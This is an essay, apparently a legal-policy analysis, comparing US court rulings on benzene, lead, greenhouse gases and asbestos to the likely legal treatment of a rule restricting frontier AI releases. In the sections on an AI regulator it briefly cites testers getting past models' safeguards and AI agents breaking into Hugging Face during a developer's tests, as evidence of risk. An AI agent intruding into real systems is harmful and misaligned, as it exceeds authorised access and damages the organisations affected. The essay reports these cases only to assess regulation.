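Marshall objected mainly that the plurality's test makes a hazard harder to regulate when less is known about it. Benzene-related leukaemia can take from two to more than 20 years to appear, and longer at low exposures. Employers had rarely measured the air in earlier decades, and exposures near 10 ppm had become the norm only recently. Direct evidence about exposures between 1 and 10 ppm would therefore not exist for years. Until then, workers would bear the risk that those exposures were harmful. Marshall warned that if courts insisted on a number for the risk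 anyway, the agency would have to present arbitrary assumptions as knowledge.

As with ephedra, the burden of proof also affects who does the research. A company that holds the exposure records has less reason to study them if the weaker rule stays in place while the risk is uncertain.

Stevens answered that OSHA had not tried to estimate the risk, at least partly because it believed that only absolute safety was enough. OSHA had a fair amount of evidence from exposed workers, some of it showing harm and some not. That evidence might not support a precise curve, but it could help show whether a significant risk at 10 ppm was more likely than not. He thought cautious assumptions and medical monitoring would let OSHA act before anyone died.

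This is a fair answer for benzene, which researchers had studied in several countries and for which the data soon improved. It is weaker for a substance that few people have studied, because an agency needs data on high doses to make cautious assumptions about the harm at low ones. Those assumptions also need reputable scientific support, which may be missing only because nobody has paid for the research.

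The later history of benzene supports both justices. OSHA eventually produced the numbers and reinstated the 1 ppm limit, but not until 1987. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation of occupational exposure to benzene* estimates that during the delay about 9,600 workers were exposed to between 1 and 10 ppm and another 370 to more than 10 ppm.

### Cotton dust, benzene again and 428 other substances

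In 1981 the Supreme Court returned to the question of costs in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan*, the Cotton Dust case. Textile companies argued that OSHA had to compare the costs and benefits of its limit on cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, a disabling lung disease. The Secretary of Labor and two labour organisations replied that Congress had already done the balancing when it wrote the act. The Court agreed, and held that "feasible" means capable of being done. It also kept the significant-risk requirement. Under the two cases, OSHA must first prove that a risk is significant and then reduce it as far as is technically and economically feasible, even if the cost is greater than the benefit.

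OSHA followed this sequence in its second benzene rule, *Benzene* (1987), which set an average limit of 1 ppm over eight hours and a short-term limit of 5 ppm. The evidence had improved since 1978. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that April, estimated each worker's cumulative exposure from old air samples, filling gaps by interpolation. It measured exposure in ppm-years, so ten years at 2 ppm counts as 20. Leukaemia deaths were close to the expected number below 40 ppm-years, about three times that number between 40 and 199, and about 66 times in the most exposed group.

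A worker exposed for 45 years at the old limit of 10 ppm would accumulate 450 ppm-years, which falls in the study's highest exposure group. At 1 ppm, the total would be 45 ppm-years. Leukaemia is rare, so these ratios are based on few deaths. For the whole workforce, the ratio was 3.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.4.

Published accounts of the remaining risk at 1 ppm differ. The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016) reports that OSHA's analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers. An archived health-guidance page, *Standards Regulations*, gives 5 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 over a working lifetime, assuming benzene has no safe threshold. Both figures are above the plurality's one in a thousand. If risk is proportional to exposure, they imply 50 to 100 deaths per 1,000 at the old 10 ppm limit. OSHA stopped at 1 ppm because of feasibility, and that is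 still the limit in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

OSHA could not produce this much analysis for every chemical. By 1988 it had issued only 24 substance-specific health standards, and it expected that reviewing the chemicals already in use would take decades at that rate. In 1989 it therefore set limits for 428 substances in a single rule. It tightened 212 existing limits, added 164 new ones and left 52 unchanged. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths and 55,000 illnesses a year.

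Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, challenged the rule from opposite directions. In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit, another appeals court, struck down the whole rule. The judges allowed OSHA to combine many substances in one rule, but each limit had to be justified on its own. A total of 683 deaths was not enough, because it did not show which substances caused them. For most of the substances, OSHA had summarised a few studies and declared the risk significant without estimating it. Its limit for bismuth telluride, for example, seemed to rest on a single study in which animals showed almost no effects at several times that concentration. OSHA cited no studies for the fumes from welding aluminium.

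OSHA had often set limits well below the levels at which studies had found harm, to allow for small samples and for differences between people. Scientists commonly use such safety factors, but the court objected that OSHA had not explained how it chose them. The court read the benzene case as allowing assumptions only if they had some basis in reputable scientific evidence. OSHA also said that no mathematical models existed for estimating the risks of substances that do not cause cancer. This did not persuade the judges, because the agency had estimated the risks of lead and cotton dust.

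The court criticised some limits for being too weak. OSHA calculated that its limit for vinyl bromide, a carcinogen, would leave 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, a risk it called "clearly significant". But it did not claim that a stricter limit was infeasible. It said it had lacked the time and resources for a detailed analysis.

The ruling left the older limits in force and removed the federal limit for most of the 164 newly covered substances. Multinational Monitor (1992) quoted an AFL-CIO official, Seminario, who said the court's reasoning was "not incorrect" but the outcome was "extreme and unfortunate". She would have kept the limits that nobody had challenged, which would have been a reasonable compromise on the remedy. But the case also shows a drawback of the significant-risk test. The judges accepted that most or all of the substances were probably dangerous at some level, yet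 OSHA lost because it had not shown a significant risk at the levels workers were breathing.

### What the test would mean for an AI regulator

The significant-risk requirement in the benzene case comes from the words "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment" in one statute, and it would bind an AI regulator only if Congress used similar words in that regulator's statute. Other statutes set other thresholds, including those that allow action when a pollutant may "endanger" health, which the next section covers. Congress could also write a rule for AI models into law without requiring any agency to find a significant risk.

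The case could still influence how courts read an AI statute. Stevens adopted the significant-risk requirement partly because he feared that OSHA would otherwise have almost unlimited power. A company could make the same argument against a law that did little more than require an agency to make AI "safe". An AI law that specified the kind and size of the risk it covered would be less open to that argument.

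If Congress copied the 1970 act and an agency issued the example rule, the agency would be in a position similar to OSHA's in 1978. OSHA had firm evidence of harm at high exposures but little at the lower exposures it wanted to forbid. The AI agency would have firm evidence of what models without safeguards can do in simulations, but much less evidence of what a released model with safeguards would do to real organisations. It could not assume that the released model would be dangerous because the unprotected one was. Evidence that testers keep finding ways past safeguards would help to show this, but the agency would still need some estimate of how often attackers would succeed and how many people they would hurt.

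A court would probably treat the rule's two duties differently. Stevens approved of monitoring and medical tests as a way to learn whether a limit was strict enough, and a later dispute over dust in cottonseed mills extended this reasoning. According to a Department of Justice brief, the Secretary applied the benzene test to the dust and found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits would reduce. The medical experts still unanimously recommended medical surveillance, partly to collect evidence for a better assessment, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the surveillance requirement in 1987. An agency regulating AI could defend compulsory testing in the same way, although a test that delays a release is a heavier burden than most medical examinations.

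The agency would have to find a significant risk before it could impose the duty to withhold a model. OSHA lost in 1980 because it made industry prove safety before OSHA itself had shown a significant danger. The example rule is more careful, because a developer has to prove that its safeguards work only after its model has scored above a set level. The agency would have to show that a model at that level probably poses a significant risk. It would also have to show, as Powell put it for benzene, that its rule would significantly reduce the hazard. That would be difficult if attackers could get equally capable models from developers the rule does not cover.

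### Individual risk and rare disasters

OSHA usually expresses risk as the chance that one worker will die from exposure over a working life, which it takes to be 45 years. We can apply the same measure to an AI disaster if we assume a probability. One person's yearly risk is the chance of the disaster multiplied by the share of the population it would kill. A 0.1% yearly chance of an event that kills a tenth of the population gives each person a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 4.5 in 1,000 over 45 years. A 1% yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 of 340 million Americans gives each person a risk of about 1.3 in a million over 45 years.

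The table compares these invented disasters with benzene at 1 ppm. The benzene row uses the estimate of 5 deaths per 1,000 and the 35,000 workers OSHA expected its 1978 rule to protect.

| Hazard | Chance of at least one event in 45 years | Average deaths per year | Risk to each person over 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% yearly chance of killing 34 million | 4.4% | 34,000 | 4.5 in 1,000 |
| 1% yearly chance of killing 1,000 | 36% | 10 | 1.3 in a million |
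| Benzene at 1 ppm | Not applicable | About 4 | 5 in 1,000 |

The larger disaster would easily count as significant by the plurality's illustration, because it reaches one in a thousand at a yearly probability of only about 1 in 4,500. But the agency would have to prove that the yearly probability was more likely than not at least that high, and tests of models' capabilities cannot establish this. Expert judgment might, since five justices were willing to let OSHA rely on it when no better method existed. A court would then have to decide whether the experts had a scientific basis for their figures.

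The smaller disaster is ten times as likely, with a more than one-in-three chance of happening within 45 years, but the risk to each person is far below one in a thousand. Even if it happened every year, killing a thousand Americans each time, each person's risk over 45 years would be only about 0.13 in 1,000. By this measure, an agency might be unable to regulate the technology responsible.

This is because the measure divides the deaths among everyone who might be a victim. Benzene's victims come from a small group, so each member's risk is high even though the total number of deaths is low. The smaller AI disaster would cause more than twice as many deaths a year on average but spread the risk over the whole country. The result therefore depends on which population the agency chooses. If attackers could strike only one city of a million people, the risk to each resident would be about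 0.45 in 1,000, or 340 times the national figure.

Individual risk also doesn't depend on whether people die separately or together. A hazard that kills 34,000 people every year and one that kills 34 million once in a thousand years give each person the same risk. Many people would consider the second much worse, because it could destroy the hospitals and governments that survivors depend on. The Dutch nuclear limit described earlier reflects a similar view. A sudden disaster also gives a regulator less chance to correct a mistake. OSHA could set a benzene limit, watch for abnormal blood tests and tighten the limit if they appeared, but the first clear sign that an AI rule was too weak might be a disaster.

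An agency might be able to avoid measuring risk per person. Stevens left OSHA to decide in the first instance which risks were significant, and the Eleventh Circuit noted that OSHA had met the requirement by estimating either each worker's risk or the number of workers likely to suffer harm. An AI agency could try to rely on the 36% chance of a thousand deaths. Its opponents would answer that both of the plurality's illustrations concern the risk to one person. Marshall warned in a footnote against reading the act to exclude substances that pose a small risk to each worker but would kill many workers in total. Congress could settle the question for AI by defining the risk as the chance of an event of a given size.

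## Leaded petrol and greenhouse gases: US statutes that allow action before harm is shown

Some American statutes already let an agency consider how bad a harm would be as well as how likely it is. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can restrict a petrol additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The leading decision on those words is *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, split five to four over whether the EPA could limit lead in petrol before anyone had proved that exhaust fumes were poisoning people.

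### The evidence against lead

Refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 to raise its octane rating, and by the mid-1970s about 90% of American petrol contained it. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large doses and that the body can absorb it from the air. The dispute was about how much exhaust fumes added to the lead people already got from food and, for some children, from flaking paint.

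In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of petrol in steps, reaching 0.5 grams a gallon after five years. It treated 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as a warning level, although clear symptoms of poisoning usually appeared only at 80 or more. The agency relied on many studies, none of them conclusive.

| Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation from a feeding experiment | A typical adult breathing the air in parts of some large cities would reach the warning level within a year | Relied on one man's blood and on estimates of how much inhaled lead the body absorbs |
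| Prisoners who volunteered to live in a chamber with leaded air | Average blood lead rose from about 20 to 37 micrograms in 18 weeks | The air held about twice as much lead as the worst city air |
| Tracer experiment | About 28% of one man's blood lead came from the air | Only two subjects, with preliminary results for the second |
| Survey of seven cities | City residents had more lead in their blood than people in nearby suburbs | New Yorkers had less than Philadelphians, despite breathing more |
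| Survey of children in Newark | Children within 100 feet of busy roads had higher blood lead | Researchers could not control for every other source |

The lead companies' best evidence came from the same seven-city survey, in which only three of 1,935 people exceeded the warning level. The EPA relied instead on studies of groups such as police officers and parking attendants, who worked near traffic.

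A panel of the court first struck down the rule by two votes to one. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel required the EPA to show that exhaust fumes added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. The full court then reheard the case and upheld the rule.

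### What "endanger" means

Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, began with the ordinary meaning of "endanger". A hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so a danger can exist without injury. Another section of the act applied to pollutants that have "an adverse effect" on health, and Wright read that phrase as requiring actual harm. He concluded that Congress had chosen different words for lead because it wanted the EPA to act earlier.

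The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that harm must at least be probable. Wright disagreed because he thought danger depends on both probability and severity, so the public can be in danger from "a lesser risk of a greater harm" or from a greater risk of a lesser one. He relied on *Reserve Mining* (1975), in which a company was dumping asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior. Nobody had shown that drinking such fibres causes cancer, but another appeals court found a reasonable medical concern and held that this was enough to make the company stop. Because the risk was fairly remote, the court gave the company a reasonable time to do so instead of closing the plant at once.

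Ethyl also argued that exhaust lead had to be dangerous by itself before the EPA could regulate it. Wright answered with the example of someone who has 30 micrograms of lead in the blood from air and another 30 from food. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the total of 60 would be. On Ethyl's reading, the EPA could never act in such cases, however dangerous the total.

### The sliding scale in numbers

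Wright wrote that the probability needed to justify regulation falls as the possible harm grows. The table applies this idea to three invented hazards. Expected deaths are the yearly probability multiplied by the number of people who would die.

| Hazard | Yearly probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory explosion | 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Epidemic from a laboratory leak | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 10 |
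| Scaffolding collapse | 6 in 10 | 1 | 0.6 |

The explosion and the epidemic have equal expected harm, so a pure sliding scale treats them alike. Ethyl's test would allow action only against the scaffolding, which is by far the least harmful of the three but the only one more likely than not to cause harm in a given year.

But Wright added in a footnote that the principle of multiplying probability by severity must stay within reasonable limits. He cited an earlier case in which the court had considered the worst kind of nuclear reactor accident so unlikely that regulators needed to give it only minimal attention in an environmental study. He did not say how unlikely a harm must be to fall outside those limits, so a court could exclude the epidemic and still allow action against the explosion.

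Very small probabilities are also harder to estimate. Suppose an agency acts against any hazard with at least five expected deaths a year. Accident records might put the chance of the explosion between 1 in 20 and 1 in 5, which gives 5 to 20 expected deaths and justifies action across the whole range. Experts might put the chance of the epidemic between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, which gives 1 to 100 expected deaths, a range that includes numbers below and above the threshold. The sliding scale cannot settle the second case, so the result depends on how much freedom the court gives the agency to choose a figure within the range.

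### The dissent and the majority's answer

Judge Wilkey, writing for three of the four dissenters, thought the majority had allowed the EPA to speculate. Even professional gamblers, he wrote, assess risks from facts and not from hunches. He accepted that lead from food and paint counted towards total exposure, but he wanted evidence for every link between exhaust fumes and harm. He also denied that an agency could prove potential harm without evidence of past harm. Americans had burned leaded petrol for 50 years, he argued, so any danger should already have been visible.

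Wilkey also had support from government scientists. Officials from the White House science office and the health, interior and commerce departments had criticised the EPA's earlier drafts. The EPA then added new studies to its final health report without a further formal comment period. The fourth dissenter, Judge MacKinnon, agreed that the act was precautionary, but he would have sent the rule back so that the EPA could take more comments and show a firmer factual basis for it.

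Wright replied that lead from cars had been in the air at current levels for only 15 to 20 years, so nobody had yet breathed that much for a lifetime. Researchers could not find an unexposed population for comparison, and they could not ethically poison people to speed up the research. If the EPA waited for certainty, it could act only after the harm had occurred. The agency could not act on "hunches or wild guesses", but it could draw conclusions from trends, incomplete data and theoretical projections. It could also base a finding on many inconclusive studies taken together, even if no single study proved it.

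This last argument is sound if the studies have different weaknesses, as the lead studies did. The chamber experiment accounted for diet but used unusually dirty air, while the city surveys measured ordinary air but did not control for diet. Wright's answer on the seven-city survey is less convincing. He explained why studies of heavily exposed workers can give early warning of harm to everyone else, but Wilkey pointed out that the EPA had never given that explanation. National surveys later found that average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead. That supports the EPA's judgment, although neither side had this evidence at the time.

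### How closely courts check the evidence

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agencies, a court sets aside a rule that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", so the majority did not have to decide whether the EPA was right. Wright required only a rational basis for the rule, as the judges later did for the ephedra ban, and not a preponderance of the evidence. He said the court might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead.

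Two judges in the majority disagreed about how far a court should examine the science. Chief Judge Bazelon thought that judges without technical training should focus on whether the agency had followed a fair and open procedure. Judge Leventhal, who called for "restraint" but not "abdication", answered that they had to learn enough to test the agency's reasoning.

The Supreme Court took a position close to Leventhal's in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal traffic-safety agency had cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It expected most manufacturers to fit belts that drivers could detach, so it considered the benefits too uncertain. The Court held the cancellation arbitrary, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Under the Court's test, an agency's decision is arbitrary if the agency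 ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence. The agency cannot simply cite uncertainty, and the same test applies to repealing a rule as to making one.

Courts are more lenient about scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction that licensing boards assume permanently buried nuclear waste would not leak. Nobody could test this assumption because no permanent repository existed. The Court accepted it partly because the Commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, and said that judges must generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Deference therefore helped the Commission to treat an uncertain risk as zero, although in *Ethyl* it had helped an agency to regulate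 one.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended 40 years of deference to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes. Judges must now decide the best reading themselves, but the Court said they should still defer to agencies on facts and policy. If *Ethyl* came up for the first time today, judges would decide for themselves whether "endanger" includes unproven harm, and then ask only whether the EPA had reasonably found a danger.

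### Greenhouse gases

In 1977 Congress endorsed the *Ethyl* decision by amending the Clean Air Act. Section 202, which covers new vehicles, now requires the EPA to set standards for emissions that, in its judgment, contribute to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

That requirement led to a dispute after the EPA rejected a petition in 2003 to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA argued that it had no authority to do so, that the science was uncertain, and that regulation would be unwise at the time. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency 5–4, holding that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act. The EPA could decline to act only if it found that they did not contribute to climate change, or if it gave a reasonable explanation, based on the statute, for not deciding whether they did.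 Uncertainty justified not deciding only if it was so profound that the EPA could not make a reasoned judgment. Justice Stevens's opinion for the Court required the EPA to justify its failure to act, whereas his leading opinion in the benzene case had required the workplace agency to justify acting on uncertain evidence.

In its 2009 endangerment finding, the EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Industry groups and several states objected that the agency had not said what temperature or concentration of gases would be dangerous. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). Relying on *Ethyl*, the court held that the EPA did not need a numerical threshold and could use scientific assessments by bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling on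 the endangerment finding.

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed the finding, along with all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. Its main argument is that section 202 does not let it regulate vehicles in response to global climate change. If that is correct, the strength of the climate evidence is legally irrelevant. According to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, the EPA relied partly on *Loper Bright* and partly on the major questions doctrine, which a later section covers. The EPA had also proposed new scientific findings as an alternative ground for the repeal, but according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it expressly declined to make them in the final rule.

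Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) argue in *Eliminating the Foundation* that the repeal still depends on one scientific conclusion, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to matter. In April, sixteen health and environmental groups asked the EPA to reconsider its similar claim that cutting these emissions is "futile".

The distinction affects how a court will review the repeal. Judges will decide the meaning of section 202 without deferring to the EPA. If they accept its reading, the EPA could not reinstate the vehicle standards even with overwhelming evidence of danger. If they reject it, the EPA cannot defend the repeal with the scientific findings it dropped, because a court may uphold a rule only on grounds that the agency gave. The claim that vehicle emissions are too small to matter would have to pass the *State Farm* test.

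The EPA's legal argument conflicts with the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling that section 202 covers greenhouse gases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) finds the EPA's arguments unpersuasive because *Loper Bright* left earlier rulings on the meaning of statutes in place, although its author sympathises with the EPA's reading and once drafted a brief supporting it. The Supreme Court could still overrule its 2007 decision. Nilsen (2026) notes in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate* that all five justices in the 2007 majority have left, while three of the four dissenters remain.

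Even Keel News (2026) reported that the repeal took effect on 20 April. A group of 17 health and environmental organisations had already challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, and a coalition led by four state attorneys general followed in March. Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, reports in the blog post *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* that the court at first set deadlines only for preliminary motions, and that the challengers asked it in May to suspend the repeal. In mid-August, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026), which also favours the repeal, reported that motions were still undecided and that the court had set no timetable for the main arguments. A ruling on the merits by the end of 2026 was therefore unlikely, and one of the challengers' lawyers told Nilsen that the case would take a few years. The repeal remains in force during the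 case unless the court suspends it.

### An "endanger" statute for AI

Suppose Congress let an agency regulate any AI model whose release "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public, and the agency issued the example rule. *Ethyl* and the 1977 amendment would support reading those words to include harm that nobody has yet seen. But unlike lead, which poisons people directly, a model mostly endangers them through criminals who misuse it. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves whether the statute covers misuse, so Congress would be wise to mention misuse in the text.

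The evidence on cyber-attacks would probably be enough for a finding. It covers several links between a model and a victim:

- Models have broken into a hardened simulated network, which shows that they have the ability.
- Government testers have repeatedly got past models' safeguards, which suggests that attackers could use that ability.
- AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a developer's own tests, which shows that they can harm a real company.

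None of this proves that a released model would cause serious damage, but under *Ethyl* the agency would not need a single conclusive study. It would need evidence that the model adds significantly to the danger, but it would not have to show that the model was dangerous by itself. Attackers already have other tools, much as city children already had lead in their blood from food and paint.

More tests on simulated networks would do little to strengthen this case, because they would probably also have no safeguards on the model and no human defenders on the network. The agency would gain more from tests with the safeguards switched on, or from investigations of real attacks that established what the AI contributed.

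A finding on biological weapons would be harder to defend. Under *State Farm*, the agency could not ignore the laboratory trial that found no significant benefit to novices. Wilkey similarly thought the EPA should have explained why it set aside the seven-city survey. The agency could point out the trial's limits, but those limits would not be evidence of danger. Developers' statements that they cannot rule out a risk would help a little, as would the UK government's claim about non-experts if the government published the figures. Because a pandemic would be so severe, the agency could act on a lower probability of harm, but Wright's footnote about reactor accidents suggests that severity alone would not be enough. A trial showing that current models substantially help novices would make the finding much stronger.

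The agency would also have to defend the test score above which a developer must withhold a model. Experts would disagree about the right score, as they did about how much lead in the blood is dangerous. The EPA admitted that 40 micrograms was not a sharp line between health and disease, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that figure as a prudent warning level. An AI agency could defend its score in the same way if it explained which test results led it to choose that score.

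Under *State Farm*, the agency would have to consider obvious alternatives to withholding a model from everyone, such as releasing it only to vetted users. The remedy in *Reserve Mining* also suggests that a remote risk justifies a milder response than an immediate risk does, which again favours the duty to test over the duty to withhold.

The agency might also decide not to regulate. If the statute provided that the agency "may" act, as the lead provision did, a court would probably accept most reasonable explanations for waiting. If it provided that the agency "shall" act once it finds a danger, as section 202 does, people could petition for a decision and rely on *Massachusetts v. EPA* if the agency's only reason for not deciding was the remaining uncertainty. A later administration could still repeal the finding by arguing that the statute never covered AI. That argument is available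 for greenhouse gases because section 202 does not name them, and Congress could rule it out for AI by naming frontier models in the statute.

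## The asbestos ban and cost-benefit review of federal rules

An agency that has proved a danger may still have to show that its response is worth the cost. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which covers most industrial chemicals, originally let the EPA restrict a chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk", but only through "the least burdensome requirements" that would protect people adequately. In 1991 a federal appeals court applied this standard and struck down the EPA's ban on asbestos, a fibrous mineral that causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases.

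The EPA started work on asbestos in 1979. A panel it appointed reviewed more than 100 studies, and the agency held public meetings, took several rounds of comments and let opponents cross-examine most of its witnesses. The EPA concluded that asbestos might cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products, in three stages between 1990 and 1996. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

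In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), Judge Smith wrote for a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit that the EPA had not justified the ban. The panel accepted most of the agency's toxicology, including its decision to treat all types of asbestos as equally dangerous. It objected to the EPA's treatment of the alternatives to a ban, the substitutes for asbestos and the cost.

### What "least burdensome" required

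TSCA listed the EPA's possible remedies, from a total ban down to warning labels and record-keeping. The court interpreted the list to mean that, to justify a ban, the EPA had to start with the mildest remedy, work out the costs and benefits of each remedy in turn, and show that nothing short of a ban would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But the EPA had compared only two situations, a complete ban and no further regulation. It had considered five versions of the ban, which differed only in their dates.

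The EPA skipped the intermediate steps because it believed no exposure to asbestos was free of risk. The court said that Congress had not required zero risk. OSHA had lost the benzene case after making a similar assumption, although the two statutes set different tests.

The court also checked the evidence more closely than the D.C. Circuit had in the leaded petrol case. TSCA requires "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, and the Fifth Circuit considered this stricter than arbitrary-and-capricious review. It found the evidence on substitutes especially weak. PVC pipe, the most likely replacement for asbestos pipe, is made from a chemical that causes cancer. In another proceeding, the EPA had estimated that PVC plants might cause as many as 20 cancer deaths a year, whereas it expected the ban on asbestos pipe to save about three lives in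 13 years. An engineering study commissioned by the EPA also raised doubts about fitting asbestos-free brakes to cars designed for asbestos ones. The court said that the EPA had to respond to credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, though it did not expect the agency to test every substitute.

The same reasoning would apply to a frontier AI rule. If a developer has to withhold a model, some of its customers will switch to another model, perhaps one with weaker safeguards or from a developer the rule does not cover. Once a company produced credible evidence of this, the agency would have to estimate whether the rule still made people safer.

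The court also objected that the EPA had changed how it estimated exposure after its hearings ended, without giving the public a chance to comment. The new method, based on measurements from similar tasks, raised the expected number of lives saved from 120 to 168. Because AI changes quickly, an agency writing an AI rule would often receive important test results after the comment period had closed. It would then have to reopen the record, which takes time, or defend the rule on older evidence.

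### The cost of each life saved

The judges examined the ban product by product, using the EPA's own figures.

| Banned product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
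| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |

The whole rule would have cost an average of only about $2 million to $5 million per life saved. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the EPA expected to prevent. The court said it would have been tempted to uphold that part of the rule if the only dispute had been about the numbers. But Smith would not let the cheap parts of the rule make up for the expensive ones, and he found it unreasonable to spend $200–300 million to save about seven lives. In a footnote, he observed that swallowed toothpicks would probably kill more than a dozen Americans over the same 13 years.

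Those comparisons depend on the period the EPA chose. It counted lives saved only until 2000 and called later ones "unquantified benefits", although a 20-year-old starting work at the time would face workplace risks for another 30 years. It then relied on these uncounted lives to defend the most expensive bans. The court said that unquantified benefits could decide a close case but were not a "trump card" that could justify any cost.

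This was a fair criticism of the EPA, which could have extended its calculation, but it is harsher on an agency that cannot calculate the benefit at all. The court did allow the EPA to consider benefits that remain "impossible to quantify after the EPA's best attempt", which would include much of the benefit of reducing catastrophic risk from AI. But if those benefits count only in close cases, an agency could not use them to defend an expensive rule that has few other benefits.

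Part of the ban survived. An archived EPA page, *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*, lists flooring felt, rollboard and certain papers as still banned, along with any new use of asbestos. The judges allowed the ban on new uses even though nobody could estimate the cost of banning products that did not yet exist. That gives limited support to a regulator whose rule covers future AI models, because the EPA knew what asbestos did to people's lungs, while an AI regulator does not know what the next model will be able to do.

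### The 2016 amendment and the second asbestos ban

After the decision, the EPA stopped using TSCA to ban chemicals, and people long regarded the act as a dead letter, according to Rothschild (2024). Congress amended the act in 2016, removing the words "least burdensome" and separating two decisions that the old version combined. The EPA first decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, without considering costs. If it does, the EPA must restrict the chemical enough that the risk is no longer unreasonable, and it considers costs and alternatives when choosing the restrictions. Courts still require substantial evidence.

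In March 2024 the EPA used its new powers to ban several uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Industry groups challenged parts of the rule as too strict, while a trade union and public-health groups called it too weak. In June 2025, under a new administration, the EPA told the Fifth Circuit that it would reconsider the ban (Environmental Law Institute, *TSCA Section 6 Risk Management Rule (RMR) Litigation*, 2025). A year later it was defending the ban. According to ADAO (2026), a campaign group that wanted a stronger rule, a government lawyer told the judges that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ever ban a chemical.

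On 19 November 2026, the judges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (Engelhardt, 2026) dismissed every challenge without answering her, because none of the challengers had shown standing, a concrete injury that entitles them to sue. The ban therefore remains in force. According to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*, the trade associations had not supplied the necessary evidence about their members in time, and the unions and health groups could not establish standing with general claims of greater exposure to asbestos.

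A developer could easily avoid the trade associations' mistake by documenting what an AI rule would cost it. People who think the rule is too weak would find it harder to bring a challenge, because they would have to show that they in particular are threatened by a disaster that might strike anybody. If they cannot, courts will hear mostly from challengers who want less regulation.

The first court ruling on what the amended act requires had come two months earlier, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. The case concerned methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers that can kill people who breathe too much of it. The EPA's rule banned 40 uses and set strict workplace requirements for another 13, as the National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* explains. The Fifth Circuit struck down the whole rule on 15 September 2026.

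According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*, the court found no precautionary principle in TSCA and said that people who use a chemical must accept some risk. It also decided that "unreasonable risk" is a legal baseline that judges interpret for themselves under *Loper Bright*, without deferring to the EPA's scientific expertise on how much risk is too much. The court criticised one exposure limit, set at 16 ppm compared with OSHA's 125 ppm, because the EPA had derived it from a single study of 12 people without properly explaining why it set other studies aside.

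Two further holdings would matter if Congress used TSCA as a model for an AI law:

- The EPA may not declare a chemical dangerous "as a whole" and has to assess each of its uses. An AI model has far more uses than a solvent, and the example rule withholds it from everyone because of two of them.
- The EPA may not assume that workers go without protective equipment. An AI agency could not simply assume that a model's safeguards would fail, so it would need evidence like the UK testers' record of getting past them.

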